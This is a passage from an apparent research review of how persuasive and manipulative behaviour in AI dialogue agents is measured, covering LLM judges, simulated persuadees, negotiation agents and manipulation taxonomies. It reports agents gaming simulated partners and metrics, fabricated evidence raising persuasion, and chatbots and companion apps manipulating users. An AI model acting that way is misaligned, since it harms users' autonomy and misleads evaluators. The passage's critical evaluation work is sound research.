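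$$p^2 + (1-p)^2 = 0.56$$

which gives $p \approx 0.67$. A typical person would therefore match the majority about 67% of the time. (If some pairs split people more evenly than others, the figure is a little lower.) The judge's 72% is still higher, but with only 50 pairs its 95% interval runs from about 58% to 83%, so the judge may be no better than a typical person.

Bamberger and colleagues also left out one human rater at a time and checked whether that rater or the judge agreed better with the remaining raters. The judge did at least as well in 84.1% of these comparisons. This supports using the judge in place of a single human rater, at least for this topic, but doesn't show that it could replace 58 raters.

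One can also work out how often the judge would agree with one randomly chosen person:

$$0.72 \times 0.67 + 0.28 \times 0.33 \approx 0.58$$

This figure is almost the same as the 59% accuracy of the best model in the ChangeMyView test. It would be somewhat higher if the judge did better on pairs where most people agreed, and the ChangeMyView models might have done better had they seen the two replies side by side. The two studies are still much more consistent than "72%" and "slight agreement" suggest. A crowd's majority is easier to predict than an individual's response because individual quirks mostly cancel out.

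The studies also measured persuasiveness differently. In the plastics study, participants said which argument was more persuasive, but nobody measured whether their views on plastics changed. Someone can recognise a well-made argument for a ban and still oppose the ban. In the ChangeMyView data, the posters had publicly defended an opinion and then said they had revised it.

As O'Keefe's review of message testing found, the message that people rate as more persuasive is the more effective one in only 58% of comparisons. If a judge matched those ratings 72% of the time, and its mistakes were unrelated to people's mistakes, it would choose the more effective message with probability

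$$0.72 \times 0.58 + 0.28 \times 0.42 \approx 0.54$$

Real mistakes may not be independent, but the calculation shows how a judge that predicts people's preferences well could be almost useless for predicting effects.

Length might explain part of the judge's success. For the plastics arguments, length alone accounted for 48% of the variation in the judge's scores. Across four other topics and three judges, it accounted for 54% to 63%. Bamberger and colleagues adjust for length when they analyze what makes arguments score well. The judges' preference for longer arguments may be justified, since longer replies also earned more deltas on ChangeMyView. But if the majority of people usually chose the longer argument, a word count might match their choices nearly as often as the judge did, and cost much less.

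### Winning an argument by formal rules

Another approach makes the debate a game with explicit rules instead of using ratings. *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue* uses the PERSUASIO platform to run 192 debates on government intervention in healthcare, immigration and welfare. The 22 debaters were 13 computer science students and nine versions of three language models (GPT-4o, Grok 3 and Mistral Medium). Each model appeared on its own, as a team of cooperating agents, and as a team that could also look up stored arguments.

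The rules come from argumentation theory, which treats a debate as a series of moves such as claiming, asking why, giving a reason, conceding and retracting. The platform tracks which statements each debater is committed to. A debater loses by conceding the opponent's original claim or withdrawing their own. If neither happens within 40 turns, or within 30 minutes when a person is taking part, the debate is a draw.

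For the human ranking, crowd workers read pairs of four-turn excerpts from different debates and chose the more persuasive speaker. They could also call it a tie. The researchers converted both the wins and the crowd's choices into rankings with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each debater $i$ a strength $\theta_i$ such that

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{e^{\theta_i}}{e^{\theta_i} + e^{\theta_j}}$$

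The crowd ranked all nine model versions above all 13 students. Under the formal rules, a student came first and five students were in the top ten. The alpha for agreement between the two rankings was 0.410.

The paper also reports a normalised Kendall distance of 0.381, which is the share of pairs of debaters that the two rankings put in opposite orders. With 22 debaters there are 231 pairs, so 88 were reversed. Subtracting the reversed share from the share in the same order gives Kendall's correlation:

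$$\tau = (1 - 0.381) - 0.381 \approx 0.24$$

The researchers didn't run significance tests. If the rankings were unrelated, a correlation at least this far from zero would occur about 12% of the time with 22 debaters (standard error about 0.15), so the data don't clearly show that the rankings are related.

Most of the agreement also comes from the difference between models and students. Spearman's correlation, computed from the published rankings, is 0.40 for all 22 debaters, but 0.04 among the students and −0.37 among the nine model versions. GPT-4o and Grok 3 with stored arguments were the crowd's two favourites, yet they ranked last among the model versions under the formal rules. Nine versions are too few to establish a negative relation (the 95% interval runs from about −0.83 to 0.39), but a developer choosing among them would have picked different versions depending on which ranking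 they used.

The paper interprets the difference as a gap between sounding persuasive and arguing well. That may be right, but the formal ranking is itself an automatic metric that relies on language models. Each model determined whether its own moves conceded the debate. A model could therefore rise in the ranking by never conceding, or lose by conceding too readily despite having the better arguments. The researchers acknowledge this and suggest comparing the results with those of an independent adjudicator. For debates involving people, GPT-4o classified the students' moves, so its mistakes could also affect who won.

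The rankings may also differ for more ordinary reasons. The crowd saw only four turns of each debate, while the formal result could depend on all of them. Each student took part in only a handful of debates, so one unlucky concession could drop a student several places. Mistral Medium without extra agents ranked second under the rules but never debated a person.

### How raters can disagree and still produce a stable ranking

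The crowd workers in this study often disagreed about individual comparisons (alpha = 0.188), but their overall ranking was stable. The ranking from right-leaning annotators, who provided 14% of the judgements, matched the overall one with an alpha of 0.922.

This is possible because the ranking averages over many judgements. Suppose 60% of people prefer debater A to debater B. Two people will agree on this pair only $0.6^2 + 0.4^2 = 52\%$ of the time, barely more than chance. But the study collected 42 judgements for each pair of debaters, enough for A to come out ahead nearly nine times in ten. Each debater took part in 21 pairings, so the ranking draws on 882 judgements per debater.

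The subgroup comparisons somewhat overstate this stability, because each subgroup's judgements also count towards the overall ranking. Left-leaning annotators matched the overall ranking with an alpha of 0.990, but they had provided almost half of the judgements. Small groups matched it less closely, as one would expect. The 58 annotators aged over 70 provided 174 judgements, and their alpha was 0.776.

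A ranking of agents can therefore be informative even when agreement between individual raters is low. Low agreement does mean that a handful of ratings is unreliable and that a judge can't be expected to predict each one. Averaging removes only the differences between raters. If most people are impressed by fluent or long answers, adding raters will make the ranking more stable but no better at showing whose arguments change minds.

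### A predictor trained on donations

Unlike the judges above, which all predict some kind of opinion, the model in *Would You Like to Make a Donation?* (Song and Wang, 2024) was trained to predict how much money the persuadee donated. Its input is only the persuader's side of a Persuasion For Good conversation. It represents each utterance with BERT, an older language model, and uses a second network to combine these representations into an estimate in dollars. Song and Wang used the 300 annotated conversations, kept a fifth for testing and excluded donations above $5.

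The predictions correlated with the actual donations at 0.31. With about 60 test conversations, the 95% interval runs from roughly 0.06 to 0.52, so there is probably some real relation. As estimates of the amount, however, the predictions were useless. Their mean squared error was 0.1761, while the variance of the donations was 0.1663. The share of variation explained is therefore

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{0.1761}{0.1663} \approx -0.06$$

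Always guessing the average test donation would have given a smaller error. The correlation can still be positive because some predictions rose and fell with the donations, but by the wrong amounts.

Song and Wang nevertheless used the predictor to evaluate their persuasive agent. The average predicted donation was 22.8 cents for their agent, 19.5 cents for a fine-tuned GPT-2 without their strategy module and 23.6 cents for the human persuaders. They conclude that the agent comes close to human performance. But the predictor's typical error on a single conversation was about 42 cents, far larger than the differences between these averages. Averaging over many conversations reduces random errors, but it does not correct any tendency to overrate a particular agent's style.

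An agent that thanked people too early could also earn a high score from the predictor without having persuaded anyone. In the training conversations, persuaders tended to thank people who had agreed to donate. The predictor isn't given the persuadee's answer, but "thank you for your donation" could indicate it. Song and Wang didn't test their agent with people, and they say that manual evaluation would be more reliable.

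### Counting features of the text

Researchers can also try to predict persuasiveness from simple text features, without a judge. *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion* (2024) scores political messages on length, variety of vocabulary, readability, and moral and emotional language to investigate why larger models were more persuasive. These features mostly describe style, while information density, the number of factual claims a persuader makes, describes content.

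In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the logarithm of the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in attitude change across 13 groups of persuaders, the best result of any automatic indicator discussed so far. This is equivalent to a correlation of 0.94, with a 95% interval from about 0.82 to 0.98. Because the scale is logarithmic, going from 5 claims to 10 was associated with the same gain as going from 10 to 20.

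This compares groups rather than conversations, and the groups ranged from ordinary crowd workers to current AI models. Anything the AI models did much more than people, such as writing long messages quickly, would also correlate with persuasion across these groups. The AI that had to write briefly and slowly became less persuasive, but restricting length and speed together can't isolate the effect of the claims. A developer choosing between two AI agents would need to know whether the relation also holds among agents that write equally long messages.

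A count of claims also weights true and false claims equally. Of the four prompts in Anthropic's experiment, the one that allowed the models to make up facts, statistics and sources produced the most persuasive arguments overall. Rewarding an agent for information density alone could therefore teach it to invent evidence, which might also increase its effect on attitudes.

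## Simulated users in place of people

An indicator computed on simulated conversations can go wrong in two ways. The software may misread the transcript, or the simulated persuadee may react differently from a person. Let $\hat{s}$ be the success rate that the software reports, $s$ the rate at which the simulated persuadees actually agreed, and $h$ the rate at which people would have agreed. Then

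$$\hat{s} - h = (\hat{s} - s) + (s - h)$$

Sanders and colleagues checked the charity agent's intent classifier by hand, which tested the first term. Even a perfect classifier would have left the second term unchanged.

A large second term is a problem for choosing between two agents only if it differs much between them, as it does when one agent has learned to do things that work on a model but not on a person.

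### Early evidence from self-play

Some of the early evidence for self-play comes from ordinary chat rather than persuasion. Ghandeharioun and colleagues developed a self-play score that correlated at just above 0.7 with people's ratings of twelve chatbots. To build the score, they had people chat with a chatbot for at least three turns and then rate it, which produced 565 ratings. They then fitted a formula to predict the quality ratings from features of the conversation, including its sentiment, how close in meaning each reply was to the message before it, whether the chatbot asked questions, and how often the user typed "ha".

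To score a chatbot, they fitted the formula without that chatbot's conversations, applied it to the chatbot's self-play, and averaged the results. They then compared this average with the average rating from people who had talked to the same chatbot, so the correlation links self-play to live use.

It is a little surprising that this worked, because some of the features describe the user, and in self-play the chatbot's own messages have to stand in for the user's. People could also leave, and many did after writing something negative, whereas every self-play conversation ran for ten turns. Self-play may have worked because a repetitive or incoherent chatbot shows these faults whoever it talks to. A persuasive agent's success depends much more on how the other party responds, so there is less reason to expect the same result for persuasive dialogue.

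The researchers also warn against optimising a chatbot for the self-play score. They found that raising sentiment or similarity of meaning in self-play could lower people's ratings, especially of how varied the replies were. They suggest that anyone who wants to optimise the score should compute it on conversations with a different model. The charity agent's test didn't have this safeguard.

A second early result, from Deriu and Cieliebak (2019), is easy to mistake for similar evidence. In *Towards a Metric for Automated Conversational Dialogue System Evaluation and Improvement*, five chatbots trained on Twitter conversations talked to themselves, producing 500 dialogues. Three crowd workers rated each turn from 1 to 5, and the researchers trained a model to predict the ratings. Its predictions correlated with the ratings at 0.573, or 0.544 for a chatbot whose dialogues were left out of training.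 These correlations are respectable, given that the median correlation between two workers was 0.403.

But the workers only read self-play conversations, and nobody chatted with the systems. The model predicted the workers' judgements of those conversations, so the 0.573 is evidence about the first source of error only.

Deriu and Cieliebak then tried using the metric to improve a chatbot. When the metric chose among five systems' replies, people rated the resulting dialogues 3.47 on average, against 3.31 for the best single system. When they used it as the reward in reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model towards outputs that score well, the reward rose from 21.74 to 37.41, but the dialogues often became incoherent or useless. The metric tended to give high scores to empty and repeated replies, probably because its training data contained none. A simulated persuadee could fail in the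 same way if an agent trained against it starts using tactics that the simulation's developers never tested.

### When people walk away

*Deal or No Deal?* (Lewis, Yarats and colleagues, 2017) shows this failure with people. The study's agents bargain over five to seven items (books, hats and balls). Each party has its own values for the items, adding up to 10 points, and can't see the other's. If they don't reach a deal, both get nothing.

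The baseline agent imitated people's negotiations. One variant used reinforcement learning, practising against a fixed copy of the baseline. Another used rollouts, with ten candidate messages and five simulated continuations for each. The last combined both methods. All four then negotiated with the baseline, as a simulated partner, and with workers on Mechanical Turk who had been led to expect a human partner:

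| | Deals with simulated partner | Deals with people | Agent's points with simulated partner | Agent's points with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 87.9% | 76.5% | 5.4 | 4.7 |
| Reinforcement learning | 89.9% | 67.3% | 7.1 | 4.3 |
| Rollouts | 92.9% | 72.1% | 7.3 | 5.2 |
| Both | 94.4% | 57.2% | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The points are averages over all negotiations, with failed negotiations counted as 0. The deal itself shows the outcome, so the first source of error is essentially absent and the differences between partners come from how they behaved.

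The simulated partner's rate of agreement was 6.5 percentage points higher with the agent that used both methods than with the baseline, but people's rate was 19.3 points lower. The simulation overstated agreement by 11 points for the baseline and 37 points for the combined agent, so correcting every agent's rate by the same amount would not have fixed the comparison.

The simulated scores are no better a guide to results with people. The combined agent scored 2.9 points above the baseline with the simulated partner but 0.1 below it with people. The rank correlation between the two sets of scores is exactly 0, though four agents are too few to say much about the general relation.

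Lewis and colleagues attribute the difference to how hard the improved agents bargained. The agents tended to rephrase the same demand at every turn, which worked better on the simulated partner than on people, who often preferred getting nothing to giving in. The combined agent also often opened a message with "I agree" or "Deal" and then made a counter-offer, which people found frustrating. In the training data, messages that began this way usually came at the end of a negotiation, so the agent may have learned that such openings make the other party accept.

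The researchers read the results with people more favourably, because the combined agent outscored its human partners by 4.6 to 4.2, while the baseline lost to its partners by 4.7 to 5.8. This is an improvement if the aim is to beat the other party, but not if the aim is to earn points, since the combined agent earned slightly fewer than the baseline. Earning points is the closer comparison for a charity, which gains nothing when a donor comes away with less.

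### A simulated donor, step by step

Current simulated persuadees are much more capable than these. Nozue, Nakano and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Persuasive Dialogue Agents by Synthesizing Cross-Disciplinary Communication Strategies*, tested agents on simulated donors modelled on 300 real persuadees from the Persuasion For Good data. Each test went as follows:

1. A language model wrote a short persona from nine facts about one of the real persuadees, such as age, income, religion, strongest personality trait and style of decision-making.
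2. The researchers gave the persona a starting intention on a five-level scale, from "very keen" to "explicit non-donor".
3. GPT-4o played the persuadee and replied to the agent, also GPT-4o, one sentence at a time. Its instructions included donating if it felt convinced.
4. After each turn, a smaller model, GPT-4o-mini, received the persona and the conversation and answered, as the persuadee, whether it would be interested in donating. It chose from five labels, and the researchers repeated the question ten times.
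5. If most of the ten answers were "donation", the conversation ended as a success. Otherwise it went on, for up to ten turns.

The majority vote adds less protection than it seems to, because the researchers set the judge's temperature, which controls how random its answers are, to 0. Ten answers to the same question will usually be identical, so a mistake will tend to appear in all of them.

Because a dialogue stops at the first success, the chance of a false success also grows with each turn. Suppose the judge wrongly detects a donation in 3% of turns, independently each time. Over ten turns, a persuadee who never agrees would count as a success with probability $1 - 0.97^{10} \approx 0.26$. Even a correctly detected success shows only that the persuadee stated an intention to donate.

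The researchers at first instructed the persuadee to resist persuasion. This made its replies biased and repetitive, so they stopped prescribing how it should resist. That is understandable, but the amount of resistance now depends on the model's default behaviour, and a more varied persuadee may also give in more easily. The paper doesn't compare the persuadee's resistance with that of the real people behind the personas.

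In the main test, which was in Japanese, the best agent succeeded in half of its conversations with explicit non-donors. But 129 of the 300 personas (43%) started out keen or very keen to donate, and even the weakest agent got a pledge from 95% of them. The overall success rate therefore depends heavily on the mix of starting intentions, which the researchers chose.

It also depends on the language. The researchers repeated the test in English with almost the same instructions. The agents differed in the list of persuasion strategies they received: none, the ten from Persuasion For Good, or an extended set of 31 that adds techniques such as time pressure. Some versions also included descriptions of the strategies. The published counts give these success rates:

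| Strategies given to the agent | Japanese | English |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55% | 44% |
| Ten | 76% | 51% |
| Ten, with descriptions | 71% | 44% |
| 31 | 83% | 51% |
| 31, with descriptions | 83% | 60% |

The extended list without descriptions added seven percentage points in Japanese and nothing in English. Adding descriptions of its strategies made almost no difference in Japanese but added nine points in English. Nozue and colleagues suggest that the simulated persuadees are more receptive in Japanese. The agent also switched language, so its skill may have changed too. Either way, a developer who used only simulated donors and tested in only one language could draw a conclusion that fails in the other.

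The persuadee also became less willing to donate in suspiciously few conversations, only 15 of 3,000 across all ten combinations of agent and language. Real persuadees may not often become less willing either, but some of the students who talked to the charity agent were clearly annoyed by it, and Lewis and colleagues' human negotiators walked away. If pressure almost never puts off the simulated persuadee, it will seem to have no downside.

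### How people judged the simulated conversations

Nozue and colleagues also asked two annotators to compare conversations from the agent with all 31 described strategies against those from the agent with ten. They preferred the agent with 31 in 72.5% of comparisons and the agent with ten in 18.7%, and the rest were ties. Agreement between the annotators was modest (kappa 0.375).

The automatic scores favoured the same agent, by 83.3% to 76.0%. To put the two results on one scale, pair up the conversations by persona and call it an automatic win when only one agent of the pair succeeds. Wins minus losses then equals the difference in success rates, however the successes overlap:

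$$P(A \text{ only}) - P(B \text{ only}) = P(A) - P(B) = 0.833 - 0.760 \approx 0.07$$

The same subtraction for the annotators gives 0.725 − 0.187, or about 0.54, so people evidently saw a much larger difference than the success rate shows. This is partly because both agents must have succeeded with at least 59% of the personas, and the success rate counts each of those pairs as a tie, no matter how much better one conversation reads.

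In one comparison of two agents, the human and automatic results agree on which is better. This supports using the success rate to summarise the transcripts, but it is weak evidence that the simulated persuadee responds as people would. The annotators read conversations in which a model had either given in or held out, and a persuader probably looks more persuasive when the other party gives in. If GPT-4o gives in to tactics that would fail on people, the annotators' judgements could reflect the same error.

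They also rated how realistic the best agent's conversations were, giving an average of 3.73 out of 5. Low ratings often went to conversations in which the agent pressed its suggestions without much empathy. The researchers acknowledge that they still need to test with real people, and that using the same model for both parties may have biased the results.

### Giving simulated persuadees a past

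One proposed remedy is to simulate the persuadee in more detail. Zhuang, Zhang and Zhou (2026) argue in *A Thousand Faces* that beliefs and wishes alone don't determine which argument will work. For example, two people may both find camping exhausting and want a restful weekend, but one remembers a leaking tent and the other remembers doing all the shopping, driving and cooking. A better tent might persuade only the first person.

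The benchmark has 1,000 personas, five for each of 200 topics. Each persona's background covers relevant experiences, trusted sources, arguments it has already heard, and what could change its mind. Each also has past social media posts that hint at this background. Language-model agents wrote the personas from fact-checked material, and other agents reviewed them. A dialogue succeeds only if the persuadee explicitly accepts the conclusion within seven rounds, with no condition still unmet.

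The researchers used the model DeepSeek as the persuader throughout. It either argued directly, planned its arguments from a guess at the persona's beliefs and desires, or adjusted them as it estimated the persona's changing stance. They varied which model played the persuadee and, in a separate call, judged success:

| Persuadee and judge | Arguing directly | Planning from beliefs and desires | Adjusting to the estimated stance |
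|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 19.5% | 21.5% | 37.4% |
| GPT-5 nano | 25.2% | 34.5% | 48.9% |
| Qwen3.6 | 4.9% | 6.1% | 10.0% |

The same persuader using the same method had a success rate of 10%, 37% or 49%, depending on which model played the persuadee and the judge. Because both roles changed together, it's unclear whether Qwen was harder to persuade, a stricter judge, or both. The results don't show which figure is closest to the success rate with people.

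The three methods rank in the same order in every row, though, so a developer who only wants to know which is best would get the same answer from any of these models. This is more reassuring than the percentages, but agreement between models is weak evidence about people, as with the ChangeMyView judges.

On three other benchmarks, success rates ranged from 65% to 100%. Zhuang and colleagues present their lower rates as a sign of a harder test, which is fair. But lower rates don't show that the test is more realistic, since a simulated persuadee can also be too hard to persuade, and each benchmark had its own topics and rules for success.

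A comparison that held the persona and topic fixed provides better evidence for personal histories. Persuadees given the full background used 4.1 distinct personal reasons per conversation to assess arguments, compared with 2.1 for those given only a basic identity and an initial view. The share of their statements about themselves that were supported by the supplied material also rose from 63% to 85%. DeepSeek generated and scored all of these conversations. A full history evidently makes the model stick to its role and makes it less likely to invent a past that suits the argument.

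A simulated user can stick to a role without reacting like a person. The study's closest test of this is an automatic comparison with real conversations from Persuasion For Good. A language model scored how explicitly persuadees stated their own mental states, on a scale from 1 to 10. The average was 4.0 for people, 5.0 for the new personas and 5.6 for those of an earlier benchmark, CToMPersu. The new personas are closer to people but still explain themselves more, which would make it easier for a persuader to find the right argument. The topics also differed, which may account for some of the gap.

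Three computer science graduate students then rated 400 conversations on a seven-point scale, without knowing which benchmark each came from. They rated the new personas higher than those of CToMPersu for having recognisable personal reasons (6.62 against 5.91), letting these reasons shape their responses (6.63 against 6.18) and expressing them at suitable moments and in suitable detail (6.16 against 5.85). These ratings show that the conversations make sense to a reader, but not whether real people with similar histories would have changed their minds at the same points, because nobody put the same arguments to such people.

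### The same persuasion with people and with models

Chen and colleagues found that models agree only slightly with people about whether a single reply changed someone's mind, which gives some reason to expect that simulated persuadees will respond differently from people. Researchers can measure any difference by exposing both groups to the same persuasion and comparing the effects.

*AI persuading AI vs AI persuading Humans* (2025) does this for messages that promote environmentally friendly behaviour. It compares real participants with two kinds of artificial ones, which it calls simulated and synthetic. On the measure of sustainable consumption, real people's average score rose from 0.689 to 0.706. The changes were:

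| Participants | Change in sustainable consumption |
|---|---|
| Real people | 0.017 |
| Simulated | 0.139 |
| Synthetic | 0.246 |

The effect had the same direction in all three groups, but it was about 8 times as large for simulated participants as for people, and about 15 times as large for synthetic participants. These ratios are rough because the effect on people was close to zero, so a small error in measuring it would change them a lot. A developer who had tested only on simulated or synthetic participants would have expected a substantial effect on people.

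Simulated participants could still rank persuaders correctly if the inflation were the same for every persuader. A single ratio can't show whether the inflation is uniform, and in the negotiation study the error was clearly larger for some agents than for others.

The same study also measured participants' reports of their own behaviour, which were not expected to change. Real people's reports didn't, but the simulated participants' scores fell by 0.21 and the synthetic ones' by 0.17, which the paper attributes to a possible bias towards socially desirable answers. Developers could add a question like this to any simulation as a check. If the persuadee's answer changes when it has no reason to, its other answers deserve less trust.

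Finding out why people and simulations differ requires a more controlled design. In the first experiment of *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026), persuaders try to convince a scripted bot that draws rational inferences and reveals information only under set conditions. In the second, they try to convince people who act on assigned preferences instead of their own. Because these preferences don't depend on the person, differences between the two experiments should reflect how people talk, reason and share information.

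Another option is to build the persuadee so that researchers can inspect its beliefs. The simulator in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) breaks each of the persuader's messages into separate points, uses them to update a probabilistic model of what the persuadee believes, and then writes the reply. The study also measured how far language models persuaded people, with 171 participants in total. Researchers can directly compare the change in the simulator's recorded belief with the change in people's ratings. No judge has to interpret the simulated replies, so any gap between the two changes comes from the simulation and from noise in the human ratings.

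## Labelling manipulation in a conversation

The measures discussed so far track how much an agent persuades people, or appears to. A donation counts the same whether it follows an honest argument or a lie. To distinguish the two, developers have to label how the agent persuades, which requires a definition of manipulation.

### Process and outcome

*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) treats persuasion as influence on a belief or action that a person could in theory resist. Rational persuasion gives people relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulation exploits biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresents information, in ways likely to weaken people's control over their own decisions. Deception, which means causing false beliefs, is a form of manipulation, but someone can also manipulate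 without deceiving, for instance by exploiting guilt that a person really feels. Coercion doesn't count as persuasion on this account, because it openly uses threats or incentives that people can't resist.

This definition concerns the process of persuasion. Manipulation harms a person's autonomy even when it fails, and El-Sayed and colleagues call this process harm. Outcome harm is the damage that results from the changed belief or action. An agent that guilt-trips a persuadee who then gives nothing has caused only process harm. If an agent honestly explains what $50 would buy and the persuadee then donates their rent money, there is outcome harm without process harm.

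Process harm and outcome harm need different measurements. To measure process harm, raters or software can mark the manipulative passages in a transcript, whether or not anyone changed their mind. Measuring outcome harm requires real people, a control group and a judgement about whether the change was bad for them. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, therefore measure manipulative wording and its effects separately. They note that the EU's AI Act prohibits manipulative techniques only when they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. Experimenters can't test for that directly, because it would be unethical to seriously harm participants.

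### Disagreements over the definition

El-Sayed and colleagues define manipulation without requiring it to be covert or intentional. Many philosophers think it has to be covert, and some also require intention, but El-Sayed and colleagues acknowledge that the philosopher Michael Klenk has argued against covertness as a criterion. Their definition is convenient for labelling because a transcript shows neither covertness nor intention. It also seems right in some cases, since people often know that a relative is guilt-tripping them and give in anyway.

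*The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) gives hidden aims a much larger role. It identifies manipulation by how far the influence is concealed, whether it exploits vulnerabilities and whether it targets the individual, though not every feature has to be present. It treats whether the manipulation is wrong as a separate question, so an agent that secretly steers someone towards a healthier choice could be manipulating them for a good purpose. El-Sayed and colleagues consider manipulation wrong in itself, although other considerations can outweigh this. If hidden aims matter, two identical transcripts can deserve different labels, so annotators need to see the agent's instructions as well as its words.

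*MentalManip* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) defines manipulation as using language to influence someone's psychological state or perception for the manipulator's benefit. Read literally, this would exclude a persuader who guilt-trips people on behalf of Save the Children and gains nothing from it, but include an honest salesperson.

Emotion also makes manipulation hard to label. El-Sayed and colleagues accept that feelings can be part of good reasoning, and that real conversations often mix rational persuasion with manipulation. An accurate and relevant description of children in a war zone may also make the reader feel guilty, and reasonable annotators will disagree about whether to call it evidence or an appeal to guilt.

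### The taxonomy and the eight cues

From a literature review and workshops with academics, El-Sayed and colleagues compiled a list of six mechanisms by which AI systems persuade, and ranked them by their risk of process harm:

| Mechanism | Examples | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Deception and lack of transparency | Claiming to be human, false expertise | Higher |
| Manipulative strategies | Fearmongering, threats, gaslighting (making people doubt their sense of reality) | Higher |
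| Anthropomorphism | Simulated feelings, a human name | Intermediate |
| Trust and rapport | Politeness, flattery, claims of shared interests | Intermediate |
| Altering the choice environment | Defaults, decoy options, cherry-picked facts | Intermediate |
| Personalisation | Adapting to a person's views or mood | Lower |

They describe the ranking as inexact and invite others to contest it. Politeness is on the list because people are more receptive to those they trust, whether or not their arguments are good. The charity agent's friendlier tone could therefore have been a means of persuasion, although politeness isn't in itself manipulative.

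Akbulut and colleagues narrowed this down to eight cues after consulting experts in psychology, sociology, political science and economics:

- appeals to guilt
- appeals to fear
- othering and maligning (setting "us" against "them", or running others down)
- inducing doubt about one's environment
- inducing doubt about one's own perception
- false promises
- social conformity pressure
- false urgency or scarcity.

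Most of these eight cues correspond to the "manipulative strategies" in the table. They do not include flattery, simulated feelings or cherry-picking, so a transcript with none of the cues could still be manipulative.

To see how the labels work, take an invented case. A persuadee wants to think about donating, because she has read that the charity spends too much on its offices. The agent's reply has six sentences:

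| Sentence in the reply | Label |
|---|---|
| "Last year 85% of our spending went on children's programmes." | None |
| "You must be misremembering that article." | Doubt about one's perception |
| "Journalists will write anything about charities." | Doubt about one's environment, maligning |
| "Almost everyone I talk to gives a dollar." | Conformity pressure |
| "A donor is matching gifts, but only for the next five minutes." | False urgency |
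| "Could you really say no to a hungry child?" | Guilt |

Some of these labels depend on facts that aren't in the transcript, so neither an annotator nor a classifier can determine them from the text alone. If the matching offer does end in five minutes, mentioning the deadline is helpful. If the agent invented the 85%, its first sentence is deceptive, yet none of the eight cues obviously covers a made-up statistic. The labels don't depend on whether the persuadee donates.

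The score also depends on the unit of counting. Akbulut and colleagues use the share of an agent's responses that contain at least one cue:

$$\text{cue rate} = \frac{\text{responses with at least one cue}}{\text{all responses}}$$

If the agent's other nine replies contain no cues, its rate is 10%, and it would still be 10% if this reply had contained only the last sentence. They also report each cue's rate separately, which recovers some of the information the overall rate leaves out.

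### How far annotators agree

MentalManip contains 4,000 dialogues from film scripts. Manipulation is fairly rare in conversation, so the researchers first selected likely cases using 175 key phrases and a classifier. Seventeen college students then labelled the dialogues, with three students per dialogue. Their agreement on whether a dialogue was manipulative, measured by Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for more than two raters), was 0.596, and all three students agreed on 2,915 dialogues. Naming the technique was harder, since about 70% of the dialogues are manipulative by majority vote, but only 54% have a technique label that at least two students chose.

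Film characters don't talk like chatbots, or much like ordinary people. *SELF-PERCEPT* (2025) instead uses reality shows, with several people in each conversation, and *Boosting Large Language Models for Mental Manipulation Detection* (2025) collects 5,000 labelled dialogues from web videos. These dialogues sound more natural, but they still show people, rather than chatbots, manipulating others.

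In *ChatbotManip*, Contro, Deol and colleagues (2025) used language models to write both sides of conversations between a chatbot and a user. They told GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro or Llama 3.1 to have the chatbot use a named manipulation tactic, be persuasive or just be helpful. Seven people who had passed a screening test then labelled 553 of the conversations. They found manipulation in 84% of those with a named tactic, 75% of those in which the chatbot was told only to be persuasive, and 10% of those in which it was told just to be helpful. Developers of persuasive agents should be concerned that an instruction to persuade produced manipulation almost as often as an instruction to manipulate.

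On 100 conversations with three annotators each, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.61 for whether the chatbot was manipulative at all. For individual tactics it was much lower:

| Tactic | Alpha |
|---|---|
| Peer pressure | 0.59 |
| Fear enhancement | 0.40 |
| Gaslighting | 0.38 |
| Reciprocity pressure (doing a favour to create an obligation) | 0.29 |
| Emotional blackmail | 0.24 |
| Guilt-tripping | 0.23 |
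| Negging (making people feel bad about themselves) | 0.17 |

Alpha can be low when a label is rare, even if annotators nearly always agree, so Contro and colleagues also report Gwet's AC1, which is less sensitive to rarity. Agreement rises to 0.76 on AC1 for emotional blackmail but only to 0.36 for guilt-tripping, and it is 0.24 for gaslighting. Gaslighting was the most common tactic in the conversations with an instruction to persuade (56%), but with agreement this low, that figure depends heavily on who did the labelling.

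Agreement can be much better when the situation is narrow. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), two raters labelled how companion apps replied to users who said goodbye, using categories such as "premature exit" and ignoring the goodbye. Alpha was at least 0.91 for every app. On average, 37.4% of the replies from five apps were manipulative, or about 31% if the average includes a sixth app, Flourish, which produced no manipulative replies. The researchers analysed only replies on which both raters agreed, but with agreement this high they can't have excluded many.

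### How well classifiers do

Wang, Yang and colleagues tested several models on the film dialogues with unanimous labels. Without examples, GPT-4 Turbo was right 65.7% of the time, less than the roughly 69% it would have scored by labelling every dialogue manipulative. After further training on the dataset, the small open model Llama-2-13B reached 76.8%. The published precision and recall imply kappas of roughly 0.26 for GPT-4 Turbo and 0.45 for the trained Llama, both below the 0.596 among the students, who had also labelled the harder dialogues.

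Before this training, Llama's errors were mostly false positives. It labelled 879 of 899 non-manipulative dialogues as manipulative, while GPT-4 Turbo mislabelled 312. The researchers found that models tend to mistake profanity and other rudeness for manipulation. A sentiment score wouldn't help much, because the manipulative and non-manipulative dialogues had a similar mix of emotions, with joy and anger the most common in both.

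Gemini 2.5 Pro, a newer model, did better on ChatbotManip, with an F1 of 0.91 for whether a conversation was manipulative. But answering "yes" every time would score about 0.80, because annotators saw manipulation in roughly two-thirds of the conversations. A small classifier that Contro and colleagues trained scored 0.81, almost no better than that. For individual tactics, Gemini's F1 ranged from 0.46 to 0.64. It found 91% of the conversations with fear enhancement, but annotators disagreed with more than half of its "fear" labels.

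Contro and colleagues also warn that false alarms would be a serious problem in real use. Gemini's published scores imply that it flagged about 29% of the non-manipulative conversations. If only 5% of an agent's conversations were manipulative, and Gemini still found 96% of them, the share of its flags that were right would be

$$\frac{0.05 \times 0.96}{0.05 \times 0.96 + 0.95 \times 0.29} \approx 0.15$$

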